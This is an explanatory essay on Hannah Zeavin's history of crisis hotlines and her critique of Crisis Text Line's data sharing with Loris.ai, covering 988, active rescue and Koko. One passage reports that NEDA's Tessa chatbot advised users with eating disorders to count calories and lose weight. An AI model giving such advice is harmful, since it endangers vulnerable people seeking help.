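# Hannah Zeavin on Crisis Hotlines and the Crisis Text Line Data Controversy

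## What Crisis Text Line shared with Loris.ai, and what followed

Hannah Zeavin, a historian of psychiatry, psychoanalysis and media, wrote *The Distance Cure* (2021), a history of teletherapy. Teletherapy is help for mental distress given at a distance, through a medium such as letters, radio, telephone, text or software. It includes crisis hotlines, which are free services that people in acute distress can call or text, often answered by trained volunteers. Zeavin argues that suicide hotlines began as an alternative to both the psychiatrist and the police, and judges today's services by that origin. Zeavin has criticised Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit that shared conversation records with Loris.ai, a company it had helped create that sold customer service software.

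### The service and its money

Crisis Text Line grew out of DoSomething.org, a youth organisation that kept in touch with its members by text message. Some members began texting back about their own troubles, and Nancy Lublin, then the chief executive, saw a need for crisis help in a medium that young people already used (Wolf, 2017, *How Crisis Text Line is Taking Crisis Intervention to the Next Generation*). The line opened in 2013. Volunteers with about 30 hours of online training answer the texts, and paid supervisors follow the conversations in real time.

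Crisis Text Line's dataset grew from 35 million messages in the first four years, by Wolf's count, to 219 million by January 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The Waltonian, a student newspaper, reported 6.7 million conversations. That is roughly 33 messages per conversation, so a typical record contains much more about a person than the fact that they asked for help. Crisis Text Line claimed to have the largest mental health dataset in the world.

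Crisis Text Line's early money came from technology philanthropy. In June 2016 it announced that it had raised $23.8 million from Reid Hoffman, Melinda Gates, the Ballmer Group and Omidyar Network. Mashable later contrasted a "relatively paltry" income of $2.6 million in 2017 with $49 million in 2020, and linked the low figure to the board's worries about how to keep the service going. The 2017 figure makes the organisation look poorer than it was. American charities generally record an unconditional pledge as income in the year the donor makes it, so money promised in 2016 did not count as income in 2017, even if it arrived then. Crisis Text Line's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2020), which cover 2017, show spending of $10.8 million that year and net assets of $20.8 million at the end of it, enough for nearly two years at that rate. But the organisation did depend on a few rich donors,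 three of whom supplied 68% of its support and revenue in 2018.

### The path of one conversation

When someone texts Crisis Text Line, an automatic reply links to the terms of service, which The Waltonian described as 50 paragraphs long. The organisation considers anyone who keeps texting to have accepted the terms.

Software analyses the opening message before a person answers it. Experience Magazine described a system that combines trigger words with the time of day and other contextual clues to guess whether the texter needs emergency help. When more people are waiting than the volunteers can handle, those who seem to be in the greatest physical danger go first. The technology scholar danah boyd, who had sat on the board from the beginning, gives the fullest inside account of this and the later steps in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022). The ranking troubled boyd for years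 because the warning signs are not always predictable and can be biased, but boyd thought it better than answering texts in order of arrival while someone's life was at stake.

Then a volunteer takes over. The board discussed automating some conversations but decided against it at boyd's insistence. A supervisor oversees the exchange, and if the texter seems to be in imminent danger, the service may send emergency responders with or without the texter's agreement, a practice known as active rescue.

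Crisis Text Line stores each conversation, at first so that a different volunteer can continue it if the texter comes back hours or days later. Texters could have their records deleted by sending a codeword, but in practice they had to read about this right in the terms of service or think to ask a volunteer, who had learned to explain it.

Supervisors also reviewed stored conversations to give volunteers feedback, and staff used them to improve the training course and the ranking software. Outside researchers could study de-identified data under contract if their proposals passed the board's vetting process. De-identified data has had names and other identifying details removed; Crisis Text Line also calls it "scrubbed" or "anonymized".

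Crisis Text Line modeled Loris's access on the research agreements. According to boyd, the board rejected any plan to open the nonprofit's full systems to the company, and allowed it only "controlled access to scrubbed data" for building training models. It is not entirely clear whether the records stayed on Crisis Text Line's own computers. In January 2022 the nonprofit asked Loris to delete the data it had "received", which suggests that the company held copies.

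According to Crisis Text Line's *Consolidated Financial Statements with Supplementary Information* (2020), Loris aimed to use the hotline's "de-escalation techniques, emotional intelligence strategies, and training experience" to build software that trains customer service agents in real time as they deal with angry customers. By this account, Loris was selling software based on what it learned from texters' messages about calming people down, rather than selling the messages themselves.

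### A company with the same founder

Volunteers kept telling the board that their training also helped them at work and at home, so Lublin proposed selling something similar to employers. According to boyd, the board was looking for steady income at the time. It disliked billing insurers and had turned down several groups that wanted to buy the data outright. It also feared that a training business inside the nonprofit would distract from the hotline, so it let Lublin start a separate for-profit company, in which Crisis Text Line would keep a large share and the right to a board seat.

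Loris began in 2018, according to the audited accounts. In January of that year, Crisis Text Line took 5.3 million of the 10 million common shares Loris could issue, the 53% interest it reported. The nonprofit's chief executive received another 700,000. At the par value of a thousandth of a cent per share, the nonprofit's stake cost $53 and the chief executive's cost $7. Outside investors paid $2 million for preferred shares. Omidyar Network, one of the hotline's donors from 2016, also backed Loris.

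Lublin ran both organisations for at least a year and a half, according to Silicon Republic's summary of Politico's investigation. Crisis Text Line was open about the connection at the time. In *What is Loris.ai?*, a promotional text that seems to date from the period of majority ownership, the nonprofit wrote "We literally own it" and presented the company as a new way for charities to support themselves.

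Crisis Text Line and Loris also signed a licence agreement on 10 January 2018. It let Loris use and adapt the nonprofit's "materials" in return for 1% of Loris's annual net revenue above $2 million. If Loris had net revenue of $10 million in a year, Crisis Text Line would have received $80,000, compared with its expenses of $13.3 million in 2018. Loris lost about $1 million in its first year, and the revenue share had not taken effect by January 2022. Crisis Text Line could have made substantial money only from dividends or from selling its shares in Loris, and boyd remembers some directors seeing it that way.

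In its January 2022 announcement, Crisis Text Line called the relationship "open and public", which is fair as far as the company's existence and ownership go. Loris even promised in its early publicity that its software would draw on the hotline's messages as well as its training. The note on the licence in the 2017 accounts is vaguer. It covers "materials" and limits on access to training modules, but does not disclose that texters' conversations were involved.

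### From the first agreement to the last

Crisis Text Line soon lost its majority stake in Loris. In its accounts for 2019, Crisis Text Line (2020) reported a stake of no more than 50%, with "significant influence, but not control". It still valued the holding at $53, so its stake had probably shrunk because Loris issued more shares to other people, not because Crisis Text Line sold any.

Loris seems to have stopped using the data soon afterwards. Crisis Text Line later stated that Loris had accessed none since the beginning of 2020. In June 2020 Crisis Text Line's employees rebelled over how it was run, and the board removed Lublin as chief executive. The nonprofit's accounts for 2020 record a formal separation agreement with Lublin in February 2021 (Crisis Text Line, 2022). According to boyd, who chaired the board from June 2020 until the beginning of January 2021, data practices were among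 the staff's complaints but not the main one. The directors commissioned audits of privacy and security, of data governance, and of ethics and bias. They froze the agreement with Loris and planned to reconsider it in 2022, under a new permanent chief executive. When Loris asked Lublin to leave its board, the nonprofit did not send a replacement.

Based on these dates, Loris could have drawn on the conversations for about two years, from January 2018 to early 2020. The end date is Crisis Text Line's own claim, though boyd's statement that no data was shared after the leadership changed is consistent with it. The agreement stayed in force for two more years.

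On Friday 28 January 2022 Politico published Alexandra Levine's report, *Suicide hotline shares data with for-profit spinoff, raising ethical questions*. The report described the flow of data, the ownership stake, the shared chief executive and the promised share of revenue. Crisis Text Line at first defended itself, complaining that Politico had "cherry-picked and omitted information", as Vice reported. It also quoted the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy watchdog, which had once called it "a model steward of personal data". According to The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company*, EPIC objected that the praise came from a 2018 letter about data for academic research, and that it had never discussed Loris with Crisis Text Line. Vice also reported that Crisis Text Line had dismissed a volunteer, Tim Reierson, who had raised concerns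 about the sharing internally.

On Monday 31 January, Brendan Carr wrote to ask for an end to the sharing. Carr was a commissioner of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator. The letter came from him alone and the FCC issued no order, so Vice overstated it by calling it "a request from the FCC".

That evening, Crisis Text Line announced that it had ended its data-sharing relationship with Loris. Its *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* says the nonprofit had asked Loris to delete the data it had received, and had changed its own terms of service and privacy policy to match. Crisis Text Line also put a short bulleted summary at the top of the terms and promised to test better ways of asking for consent. It attributed the decision to its "community's concerns" and did not mention Carr. Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide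 prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices* describes a backlash from privacy experts, politicians and the public in the days before the announcement, and it is hard to say how much Carr's letter added to it.

The announcement said that texters and volunteers did not want the data shared, "even though" it was secure and anonymized, but it did not admit fault. In an essay published the same evening, boyd went further and wrote that "we were wrong to share texter data" with Loris.

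### What became of the data and the two organisations

Crisis Text Line asked Loris to delete the data, but no public confirmation has emerged that it did. The announcement did not mention Loris's products or require the company to withdraw or retrain them, although a model trained on conversations retains what it learned even after the conversations are deleted.

Loris went on to sell "conversation intelligence", software that analyses exchanges between companies and their customers. The analytics firm Contentsquare (2025) agreed to buy Loris on 30 July 2025 and completed the purchase on 23 October. It is unknown whether the product still contained anything built from the hotline's conversations by then. Loris had probably replaced most of its early models, because language software changed so much after 2020, but this is a guess.

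It is also unclear whether Crisis Text Line made any money from the sale. The nonprofit's *Financial Statements* (2025) list no holding in Loris at the end of 2024, but it may still have held its shares then, since an asset worth $53 on paper could easily be included in a line for "other assets".

The hotline kept growing. By March 2024 it had handled more than 9 million conversations, up from 6.7 million at the time of the Politico report, or about a million more each year. That rate is close to the text traffic of 988, the US national number for suicide and mental health crises, which opened in July 2022. FCC chairman Brendan Carr counted 2.9 million texts among the 16.5 million contacts that 988 received in its first three years (*Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, 2025).

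The larger change was in Crisis Text Line's sources of funding. When the board approved Loris, boyd recalls, government money for mental health was shrinking. In 2024, government grants supplied $22.1 million of the organization's $41.8 million in support and revenue, more than all its private contributions. Nearly all the grant money was federal, judging by the audit records in ProcurementExpress' *Crisis Text Line, Inc*, which also show $19.9 million of federal spending for 2025.

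## Zeavin's history: hotlines as an alternative to psychiatry and the police

Zeavin compares services like Crisis Text Line with the suicide hotlines of the 1950s and early 1960s, the subject of one chapter of *The Distance Cure*. The book argues that all therapy involves three parties, rather than the two most people picture: the patient, the therapist and the medium they communicate through. Treatment, Zeavin writes, "has always been triadic" (quoted in Strong, 2021). Even in an office, the medium includes the room, the fixed hour and the customs of the session, which shape what the two people can say to each other. Therapy at a distance is also about as old as psychoanalysis. Freud treated "Little Hans", a five-year-old who was afraid of horses, almost entirely by exchanging letters with the boy's father.

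Zeavin argues that distance is not the same as absence, and that each medium allows its own kind of closeness. She doesn't conclude that therapy at a distance is always good. In the Solitudes interview *The Distance Cure*, she called some of the therapies in her book harmful and others "radical scenes of care".

Reviewers mostly accepted this account. Ellcessor, in *Book Review*, praised the research but noted that it stays within the English-speaking West. Strong, a counselling psychologist, thought Zeavin used the word "therapy" loosely but liked the focus on clients rather than professionals. The loose usage matters here because the volunteers on early hotlines were not therapists and did not claim to be.

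### What the telephone changed

Hotlines did away with most of what surrounds a therapy session, including the appointment and the office, and a caller might never speak to the same volunteer twice. CHSTM, a consortium for the history of science, technology and medicine, summarises the hotline chapter as describing a service that consisted of little but speech and listening. Some lines also did without experts, and so without fees. Anonymity protected callers from being locked up for what they disclosed.

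The caller could also hang up. A patient who walks out of a consulting room has usually left a name and address, but an anonymous caller can end contact by hanging up, provided that nobody traces the call. If the service can find the caller, hanging up during a frightening conversation may prompt it to send the police. An ordinary phone call in the 1950s also left no transcript, unlike the texts that Crisis Text Line stored.

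### London, San Francisco and Los Angeles

Zeavin told this history in *S2 Episode 2* of Committable, a podcast series on forced psychiatric care, a few months before 988 opened. It begins with Chad Varah, an Anglican vicar whose first act as a clergyman was to bury a 13-year-old girl. She had killed herself after mistaking her first period for a venereal disease. Varah later urged suicidal parishioners to see a psychiatrist, but by Zeavin's account none went. They could hardly call the police either, because suicide was a crime in England. So Varah set up a telephone line in a bomb-damaged London church with Vivien Prosser, who triaged the calls.

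Zeavin places this in the "early 1950s". David Tuller's MindSite News review, *Can Virtual Therapy Meet Our Need for Intimacy?* (2022), gives the year as 1953, as do the Samaritans. Zeavin calls both suicide and attempted suicide felonies, but attempted suicide was a misdemeanour. Courts did send people to prison for it, and Parliament didn't abolish the two offences until 1961.

Varah soon needed more people to answer the calls and trained lay volunteers, who became known as the Samaritans. They offered non-judgmental listening, which they called befriending. Zeavin says that Varah never met the callers. According to the Samaritans, however, many people came to the church in person, and volunteers kept them company while they waited for Varah. That company was often all the help they wanted. If that is right, befriending owed less to the telephone than Zeavin's account implies.

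Bernard Mayes, a British priest who had moved to California and was then a closeted gay man, knew of Varah's work and started a similar line in San Francisco. Mayes kept Varah's use of telephones and volunteers but, according to Zeavin, "abandoned any idea of the psychiatrist". He went further than Varah, who had begun by sending people to psychiatrists and wanted something for those who refused to go.

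Gay callers had particular reasons to avoid psychiatrists and the police. American psychiatry's first diagnostic manual, published in 1952, classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, and the police were a threat as well. Zeavin points out that forced hospitalisation could lead to a lobotomy. A gay man who told a doctor that he wanted to die therefore gave the doctor two grounds for treating him against his will. He could tell Mayes's volunteers the same thing anonymously.

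According to Zeavin, staff at the Los Angeles Suicide Prevention Center, which two psychologists and a psychiatrist had founded, objected that Mayes's line ran around the clock and relied on peers instead of experts. They tried to shut it down, failed, and then copied it. Historians later credited them with the first American hotline.

The dates complicate this, since Zeavin puts Mayes's line in the late 1950s but Danielle Carr's review, The Nation's *The Long, Tangled History of Teletherapy*, dates it to 1961. The Los Angeles center opened in 1958, so it did not take its aim of preventing suicide from Mayes, though it could have copied his round-the-clock telephone line. The story of the attempted closure comes from Zeavin. Other accounts make more cautious claims about who was first. Carr calls Mayes's service "one of the nation's first", and This American Life's *The Call* introduces a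 priest's one-man line as what "may have been" the first.

Whether Varah founded the first hotline depends on what counts as one. A New York minister founded the National Save-a-Life League for suicidal people in 1906, and the Salvation Army opened an anti-suicide bureau in London a year later. Varah has a better claim to having founded the first lasting service built around a telephone number.

Carr's main objection is about what the history can prove. The volunteer line that served gay San Franciscans also suited churches that wanted recruits, and Carr could not tell from the book whether Zeavin thought it a model to copy. Relaxing the rules on who may provide care makes care easier to get and can bring in helpers from the callers' own communities, but it also lets in people with something to sell. Carr agrees with Zeavin that physical presence is the wrong test of good care, but finds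 no other test to replace it. This limit on the argument from origins seems right to me, because Mayes's callers had excellent reasons to avoid psychiatrists in 1961, but those reasons don't settle what a caller needs now.

 

### Staying with the caller or sending someone

Zeavin distinguishes prevention from intervention. In prevention, a hotline waits for the caller to make contact and then "sticks with the caller, no matter the outcome". Intervention adds active rescue, with or without the caller's consent. This usage is unusual, since most suicide prevention organisations would also count rescue as prevention. Zeavin says that Mayes wanted only prevention, and that the intervention side has since "largely won".

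Even in Zeavin's account, the early hotlines did not all share the same principles. The idea of saving lives whatever it took was there "from the very earliest moments", and it grew stronger as experts became involved. Zeavin (2023), in *Beyond Diagnosis*, examines *The Slender Thread*, a 1965 film about an American hotline that sits awkwardly between anonymous peer care and state power. In the film, a volunteer keeps a woman talking while the police and the telephone company trace her call. Tracing was therefore possible by then, though slow and laborious. Some early hotlines may have refused on principle to trace calls, but others may simply have found it too much trouble. The difference matters if their anonymity is to serve as a precedent.

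Zeavin updated the argument in "The Third Choice: Suicide Hotlines, Psychiatry, and the Police", published on the website Somatosphere in November 2020. Zeavin's publication list, *Other Writing*, classes it as editor-reviewed rather than peer-reviewed. The Centre for Suicide Prevention, a Canadian organisation, reproduces a passage that appears to be the essay's opening. The passage describes hotlines as free, available almost everywhere and designed to give callers control, in a space "outside the jurisdiction of psychiatry and policing".

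On 1 April 2022 Zeavin and Yana Calou published "Who's Listening When You Call a Crisis Hotline?" in Slate. Calou was director of advocacy at Trans Lifeline, a peer support line that trans people run for one another. The line has refused since its founding to send rescuers without the caller's consent, according to the Disability Visibility Project's *The New National Mental Health Crisis Line Wants to Track Your Location* (2021). Zeavin explained on Committable that the two were concerned about 988, which the government was presenting as a 911 for mental health, "but with a difference". Zeavin thought the difference would vanish if the line passed callers on to hospitals and the police. Calou and other advocates told The Markup that automatic tracing would lead to more forced interventions and betray callers' trust.

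### What 988 does

Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs the 988 line, reaffirmed in December 2022 that counsellors can use active rescue for callers at "imminent risk" of suicide. Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, objects that the policy applies well beyond people who are already dying, because it covers a suicide that might happen within an undefined "short time frame".

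Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Speaking of Suicide (2022) cites a study in which counsellors began a rescue in 13% of calls, and puts calls to 988's predecessor at 2.1 million in 2020. At that rate, there would be about 273,000 rescues a year. But the federal agency that funds 988 has said that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services, which would be fewer than 42,000 at the 2020 call volume. The higher rate probably comes from a sample of suicidal callers, and many people call about something else. The lower rate fits better with the journalist Rob Wipond's 2020 investigation. According to a later summary in Mad in America, he found that centres traced tens of thousands of calls while advertising themselves as confidential.

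Active rescue is easiest to justify when a caller has already taken an overdose and is losing consciousness, because the caller can't consent and waiting for consent means letting them die. Suicidal crises also tend to pass. Richard Seiden's *Where Are They Now?* (1978) followed up 515 people who were stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, many of them decades later. Seiden could not know how many would have survived without being stopped, but the result is strong evidence against the idea that a rescue only postpones a suicide. One opponent of forced rescue, quoted by Mad in America, grants that ending it "may indeed result in some callers' deaths", but expects that doing so would save more lives by making people less afraid to call.

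The line's administrators accept part of the criticism. In a paper on police intervention, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline (2024) acknowledges "inherent risks" in any police involvement and says that involuntary intervention can cause trauma and shame and discourage people from seeking help again. The two sides agree that forced rescue can do these harms but disagree about whether it saves enough lives to justify them.

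Rescuers do not have to be police officers. On Committable, the criminologist Jamie Livingston recommended CAHOOTS, a programme in Eugene, Oregon, that sent health workers to many mental health calls. CAHOOTS shut down in Eugene in April 2025 after losing funding. Replacing the police would make a visit less dangerous, but it would not answer Zeavin's objection if the visit still ended in forced hospitalisation.

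### Location data

Mad in America (2022) reported that before 988 opened, Vibrant lobbied for direct access to callers' locations, although its centres could already ask 911 to trace a call. In a 2021 report that EPIC quotes, FCC staff noted that people who call 911 usually want someone to come to them, while people who call a suicide line may not want to reveal where they are.

The FCC settled on a more limited measure called georouting. Mobile calls to 988 used to go to a centre that matched the caller's area code, so someone who had moved from New York to Texas and kept their number would reach a counsellor in New York. With georouting, the phone network uses the caller's approximate area to choose a nearby centre. EPIC (2024) supported this because it does not require the precise location that 911 receives. The FCC adopted the rule for mobile calls in October 2024 and extended it to texts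 in July 2025.

Georouting does not tell a counsellor where the caller is, but the older route through 911 remains. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) treats location tracking, policing and forced hospitalisation as parts of one problem. The report thanks both Zeavin and Calou, so it is not independent support for their view. In summer 2025, the 988 line removed the option that connected LGBTQ young people, some of the people Mayes had in mind, to specialised counsellors, according to WORLD's *Are LGBTQ-exclusive suicide hotlines necessary?*.

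### Do hotlines help, and does forced care harm?

Tuller complained in a review that *The Distance Cure* contains little from people who had called a hotline and does not establish whether the calls worked. Madelyn Gould and colleagues had studied this question in *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (2007), which assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American centres at the beginning and end of their calls, and 380 of them again within about three weeks. Callers became less suicidal during the call, and their hopelessness and psychological pain continued to fall afterwards. But the study had no comparison group, and people tend to call at their worst moments, so some would have improved anyway. The 65% who were not followed up may also have done worse than those who were.

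Zeavin makes a much stronger claim about harm. On the podcast, Zeavin said that "studies and studies and studies" had shown that forced hospitalisation and police intervention increase suicidality in individuals and communities, but named none of them. WHYY's *Social media posts voice concerns over 988 hotline* reports that patients hospitalised involuntarily are more likely to attempt suicide than those who chose to go. That comparison cannot show that forced hospitalisation causes the attempts, because doctors detain the people they consider most at risk. Mad in America cites a 2019 study in which hospitalised patients had far more attempts and deaths than others, but it has the same problem unless the researchers could account for everything the doctors saw.

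Better evidence was published after Zeavin spoke. In *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy studied involuntary hospitalisation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Some doctors there commit people more readily than others, and patients are assigned to them almost at random, so the researchers could compare similar people who were treated differently because they saw different doctors. Among patients whom some doctors would commit and others would not, hospitalisation roughly doubled the chance of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months.

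This is good evidence that forced hospitalisation harms patients whose cases are borderline, at least in one county. It provides little evidence about patients whom every doctor would commit, for whom the case for rescue is strongest. The patients also weren't selected for having called a hotline. The evidence that police contact causes harm is weaker. Emily Krebs, a suicide researcher, told WHYY that one in five fatal police shootings in 2019 involved a person with mental illness. That is a serious reason not to send armed officers, but it does not show that a police visit makes the survivors more suicidal.

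The effect on people who never call could matter more than any of this. In a survey of 43 hotline users reported by Mad in America, all but one said that the absence of a police response was somewhat or very important in choosing a line. The respondents were volunteers who had all used a hotline, so the survey cannot show how many people avoid hotlines altogether because they fear the police. Comparing Trans Lifeline with 988 would not show this either, because the two lines serve such different callers. In a fairer test, some 988 centres would stop forced rescues while similar centres continued them, and researchers would track calls and deaths in the areas served by each group.

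## Zeavin's case against the data sharing

Zeavin thinks Crisis Text Line meets an important need by letting people seek help without speaking, so a parent in the next room or a violent partner cannot overhear. Children often have no privacy at home or at school. Zeavin said about half of the line's users were under 18, and she praised its "amazing work" in reaching children on a large scale.

Zeavin made these remarks on 8 June 2023 on *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, a podcast from the DAIR Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The hosts are Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, the institute's director of research. The interview seems to be Zeavin's fullest public criticism of the data sharing, and came 16 months after Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement. Her 2020 essay on hotlines entered the debate earlier, when the podcast episode *Crisis Shame Line* recommended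 it after Politico's report. She wrote the essay before that report, so she did not devise its historical argument to fit the Loris case.

Texting hides a conversation from people nearby but leaves the service with a written record of it. Zeavin objects mostly to what Crisis Text Line did with that record.

### Data ethics and clinical ethics

Zeavin said that when companies try to automate mental health care, often "only data ethics, say, apply", which she called choosing "the lower standard". Data ethics here means rules for handling information, such as removing names and limiting access. Clinical ethics means the duties owed to a person receiving mental health care, which Zeavin did not list but which normally include keeping what the person says confidential and not exploiting their need for help. A hospital that passed therapy notes to a call-centre company would wrong its patients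 even if it removed every name first.

The organisation's public replies fit this description. When Crisis Text Line ended the sharing, it still stressed that the data was "handled securely, anonymized and scrubbed". WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* called this kind of answer a distraction. It asked readers whether they would keep texting if an automatic reply warned them that a for-profit subsidiary would use the conversation to build customer support tools.

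But data ethics, taken seriously, also condemns the arrangement. EPIC, which isn't concerned with the history of hotlines, said that commercial use of crisis messages "crosses an ethical line" however thoroughly they are anonymised. Hanna similarly said in the interview that Crisis Text Line had set a low bar even for data ethics.

Crisis Text Line's own rules had once been stricter. In *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"*, Reierson (2024), the volunteer whom Crisis Text Line dismissed, quotes the organisation's 2016 instructions to researchers, which ruled out commercial use with the words "Never ever ever." That promise had disappeared from the website by late July 2017, less than four months before the creation of Loris. Reierson also cites a member of the organisation's Data Ethics Committee who said that it had not told the committee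 about these plans.

Clinical ethics is also an awkward standard for Zeavin, because she values the early hotlines for not being psychiatric, and their volunteers were not clinicians. She could answer that the duty comes from the caller's vulnerability rather than the helper's licence, which seems right. The harder problem is that clinicians may override a patient's refusal when they think a life is in danger. boyd describes learning from the organisation's clinical team "when consent undermines ethical action", and defends sending emergency responders to texters who have not agreed to it. So the standard Zeavin wants for the Loris agreement would, as many clinicians understand it, permit the police visits she opposes. Her argument needs a narrower standard, such as a duty of confidentiality for anyone who offers help in a crisis.

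American law did not impose such a duty here. According to Scientific American, the main federal health privacy law does not apply to mental health technology sold directly to consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, does not cover data gathered by nonprofits. Reierson says Carr nevertheless wrote to the FTC on 22 March 2022 asking it to investigate Crisis Text Line's consent practices.

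### Koko and Tessa

Zeavin contrasted the two kinds of ethics while discussing Koko, an online peer support service. She first said that Koko had replaced its volunteers with ChatGPT without telling users. Bender corrected her, saying that the volunteers had stayed and that Koko had offered them drafts by GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, which they could edit or send. Bender's version matches a January 2023 announcement by Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, who said that about 4,000 people had received support this way.

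After an outcry, Morris insisted that everyone had known about the feature. Bender took this to mean the volunteers, not the people asking for help. Zeavin agreed, and asked whether those responsible had forgotten that they were running "a mental health care service". People still dispute whether the recipients knew. If they did not, Koko deceived them about the help itself, because the comforting words might not have come from a person. Crisis Text Line's texters did hear from a person. Loris used their conversations afterwards, which did not change the help they received, so this looks more like a breach of confidence than a deception about care.

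Tessa was a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, chose to replace its helpline. Six paid staff and up to 200 volunteers had run the line. Demand rose during the pandemic, and the exhausted staff voted to unionise. Managers then told them the line would close and NEDA would move to Tessa around 1 June 2023. Hanna called this retaliation, which NEDA denied. A NEDA vice president told NPR that more crisis calls meant more legal liability and that the volunteers lacked crisis training. Zeavin replied that volunteers are often well prepared. She had trained for four months before answering calls on a rape crisis line.

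Tessa failed within days. Sharon Maxwell, who had recovered from an eating disorder, reported that the chatbot recommended losing one to two pounds a week, counting calories and measuring body fat with calipers. NEDA at first rejected her account, but took Tessa down after seeing screenshots. The researchers behind Tessa had given it a limited set of prepared answers. Their studies compared its users with people on a waiting list, not with people who talked to a volunteer. Bender suspected that someone had added a language model since those studies. Cass, the company that ran Tessa, later told NPR that it had added generative AI in a 2022 upgrade.

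Zeavin sees the volunteer and the bot as two mid-century answers to the problem of how to treat many people cheaply. NEDA moved from volunteers to a bot, Tessa. Crisis Text Line did not make that move, because its board had rejected automated conversations, and the Tessa case involved no sale or reuse of callers' words. The case is therefore weak evidence about the Loris agreement, but it shows how quickly a charity can give up human listeners when they become expensive or troublesome. Just Tech's *The Problem of Generative AI in Crisis Support* reports that other American helplines, including the Trevor Project and RAINN, have worked with companies such as Google and Amazon to build AI into their services.

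### Matching words

Zeavin also objected to how Crisis Text Line sorted people by the words they used. Politico reported, for example, that "mg" together with "rubber band" gave a 99% match for substance abuse. Zeavin called the method "highly reductive" and said, "this isn't mental health care, it's matching."

Bender asked what a 99% match could mean. It most likely means that 99% of past conversations containing both terms were about drugs. A rule that flags such conversations could be that accurate and still miss nearly everyone who needs help with drugs. Suppose 200 of 100,000 conversations contain both terms, and 198 of those are about drugs. If 5,000 of the 100,000 are about drugs, the rule finds only about 4% of them.

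Still, the software only ordered the queue, and a volunteer then answered. Hospitals also rank patients before treating them, and Bender accepted that ranking texters by urgency could reduce harm. Zeavin dismissed the measures that services use to predict suicide as "bunk". Predicting who will die by suicide over the following months or years is very hard, but a triage system has the easier task of spotting a message from someone who says they have already taken pills. Her objection has more force where software gives a person what she called a "soft diagnosis" before anyone has listened to them. The Samaritans, by contrast, befriended callers without requiring them to fit a category.

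### A charity run as a startup

Lublin had described the hotline as a "tech startup", and Zeavin said this kind of language makes her expect trouble. Vice reported that in 2020 Lublin also called it "a data first company". Zeavin thought it worse that Lublin ran both the hotline and Loris. She said the two were supposed to have a firewall between them, "but we all know how that goes".

The record supports much of this. According to Mashable's *Crisis Text Line tried to monetize its users* (2022), Lublin proposed turning the nonprofit's user data and insights into a corporate training programme to bring in money. A chief executive with shares in the buyer has a reason to be generous with the seller's property, whatever the person's motives. But the board approved the deal, and it had also refused offers to buy the data outright. boyd voted for Loris hoping that teaching more people to handle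 a crisis would reduce the need for a hotline. The startup model made the deal easier to imagine, but a board that didn't see itself as running a startup might have made the same choice when short of money, since NEDA was not a startup and also treated its helpline as a cost to cut.

Bender criticised the model for a different reason. An investor had praised the hotline's "accelerating growth", but a crisis service grows only when more people are in crisis or more of them hear about it.

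Zeavin focuses on the texters, but the calming techniques that Loris wanted came from unpaid volunteers. Bedor Hiland (2022), in *How Smart Tech Tried to Solve the Mental Health Crisis*, reports that Crisis Text Line considered paying the volunteers but decided instead to reward them with "levels" that came with water bottles, T-shirts and coupons.

### Who bears the cost

Zeavin found the arrangement especially upsetting because the people who use free hotlines often cannot afford "one-to-one therapy in a shrink's office". Bedor Hiland extends this point to consent, arguing that a service cannot claim to reach people who have no other help and also tell those who dislike its terms to go elsewhere.

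Crisis Text Line's own figures support the premise. In *Response From Crisis Text Line*, Trujillo (2025), its chief executive, writes that about two-thirds of texters who answered an optional survey had no access to professional mental health support. Texters who answered may differ from those who didn't, and a teenager may lack a therapist because a parent refuses, not because of the price. Even so, many texters probably had few alternatives.

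Paying for therapy does not necessarily protect people's privacy. In 2023 the FTC accused BetterHelp, an online therapy company, of sharing its paying customers' health data with Facebook and other firms for advertising. Poor people have less choice of service, but they are not the only ones who lose privacy.

### Anonymity and the argument from history

Zeavin described the early hotline as more anonymous than Alcoholics Anonymous, whose members give only first names but still see each other's faces. She argued that a chatbot "de-anonymizes" people by collecting what they say, although it seems even more anonymous than a hotline because no human is listening. Hanna extended the point to Loris, arguing that data used to train another system is no longer anonymous, even if nobody learns whose it is, because the system uses people's testimony for other purposes.

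That stretches the word "anonymous" too far. A record is anonymous if nobody can work out whom it describes, and using it to train software does not by itself identify anyone. boyd concedes that someone might re-identify a texter from scrubbed messages, but that possibility does not mean a texter has been identified. The Loris agreement did clearly break the expectation that a conversation would stay within the service.

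The history alone can't show that reusing the data is wrong. Varah and Mayes had no transcripts, so they never had to decide what to do with them. A service may also have good reasons to depart from its founder's first plan, as Varah's did when demand grew and he trained lay volunteers to take calls he had first answered himself. The history also doesn't distinguish sharing data with Loris from uses that seem easier to defend, such as training volunteers. boyd argues that refusing to learn from past conversations in that training would have been unethical, because the next texter would get worse help.

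Zeavin's history gives a practical reason for caution. People called the early lines because they trusted them to keep their troubles private, and a service that relies on such trust can lose callers by abusing it. Crisis Text Line had no visible large loss after the scandal and still handled about a million conversations a year, though that total doesn't include people who stayed away. A better moral argument, based on the texters' expectations, is that they sent their messages to get help and the organisation used them for a purpose many would have refused if asked.

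### Whether the data was "sold" for Uber and Lyft

Zeavin said that Crisis Text Line "sold the anonymized data to Loris AI" to help build better customer service bots for Uber and Lyft. Several details are wrong. Crisis Text Line licensed the data in return for a share of revenue rather than selling it, and boyd's rule was "No selling of data, period." Trujillo says the nonprofit never gained financially.

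Many others also said that Crisis Text Line "sold" the data, including Techdirt's *Suicide Hotline Collected, Monetized The Data Of Desperate People* (2022) and Bedor Hiland. "Licensed for commercial use" would be more accurate, but that does little to defend the organisation, because it still gave a company access to the conversations under a deal that could have made the nonprofit money but did not.

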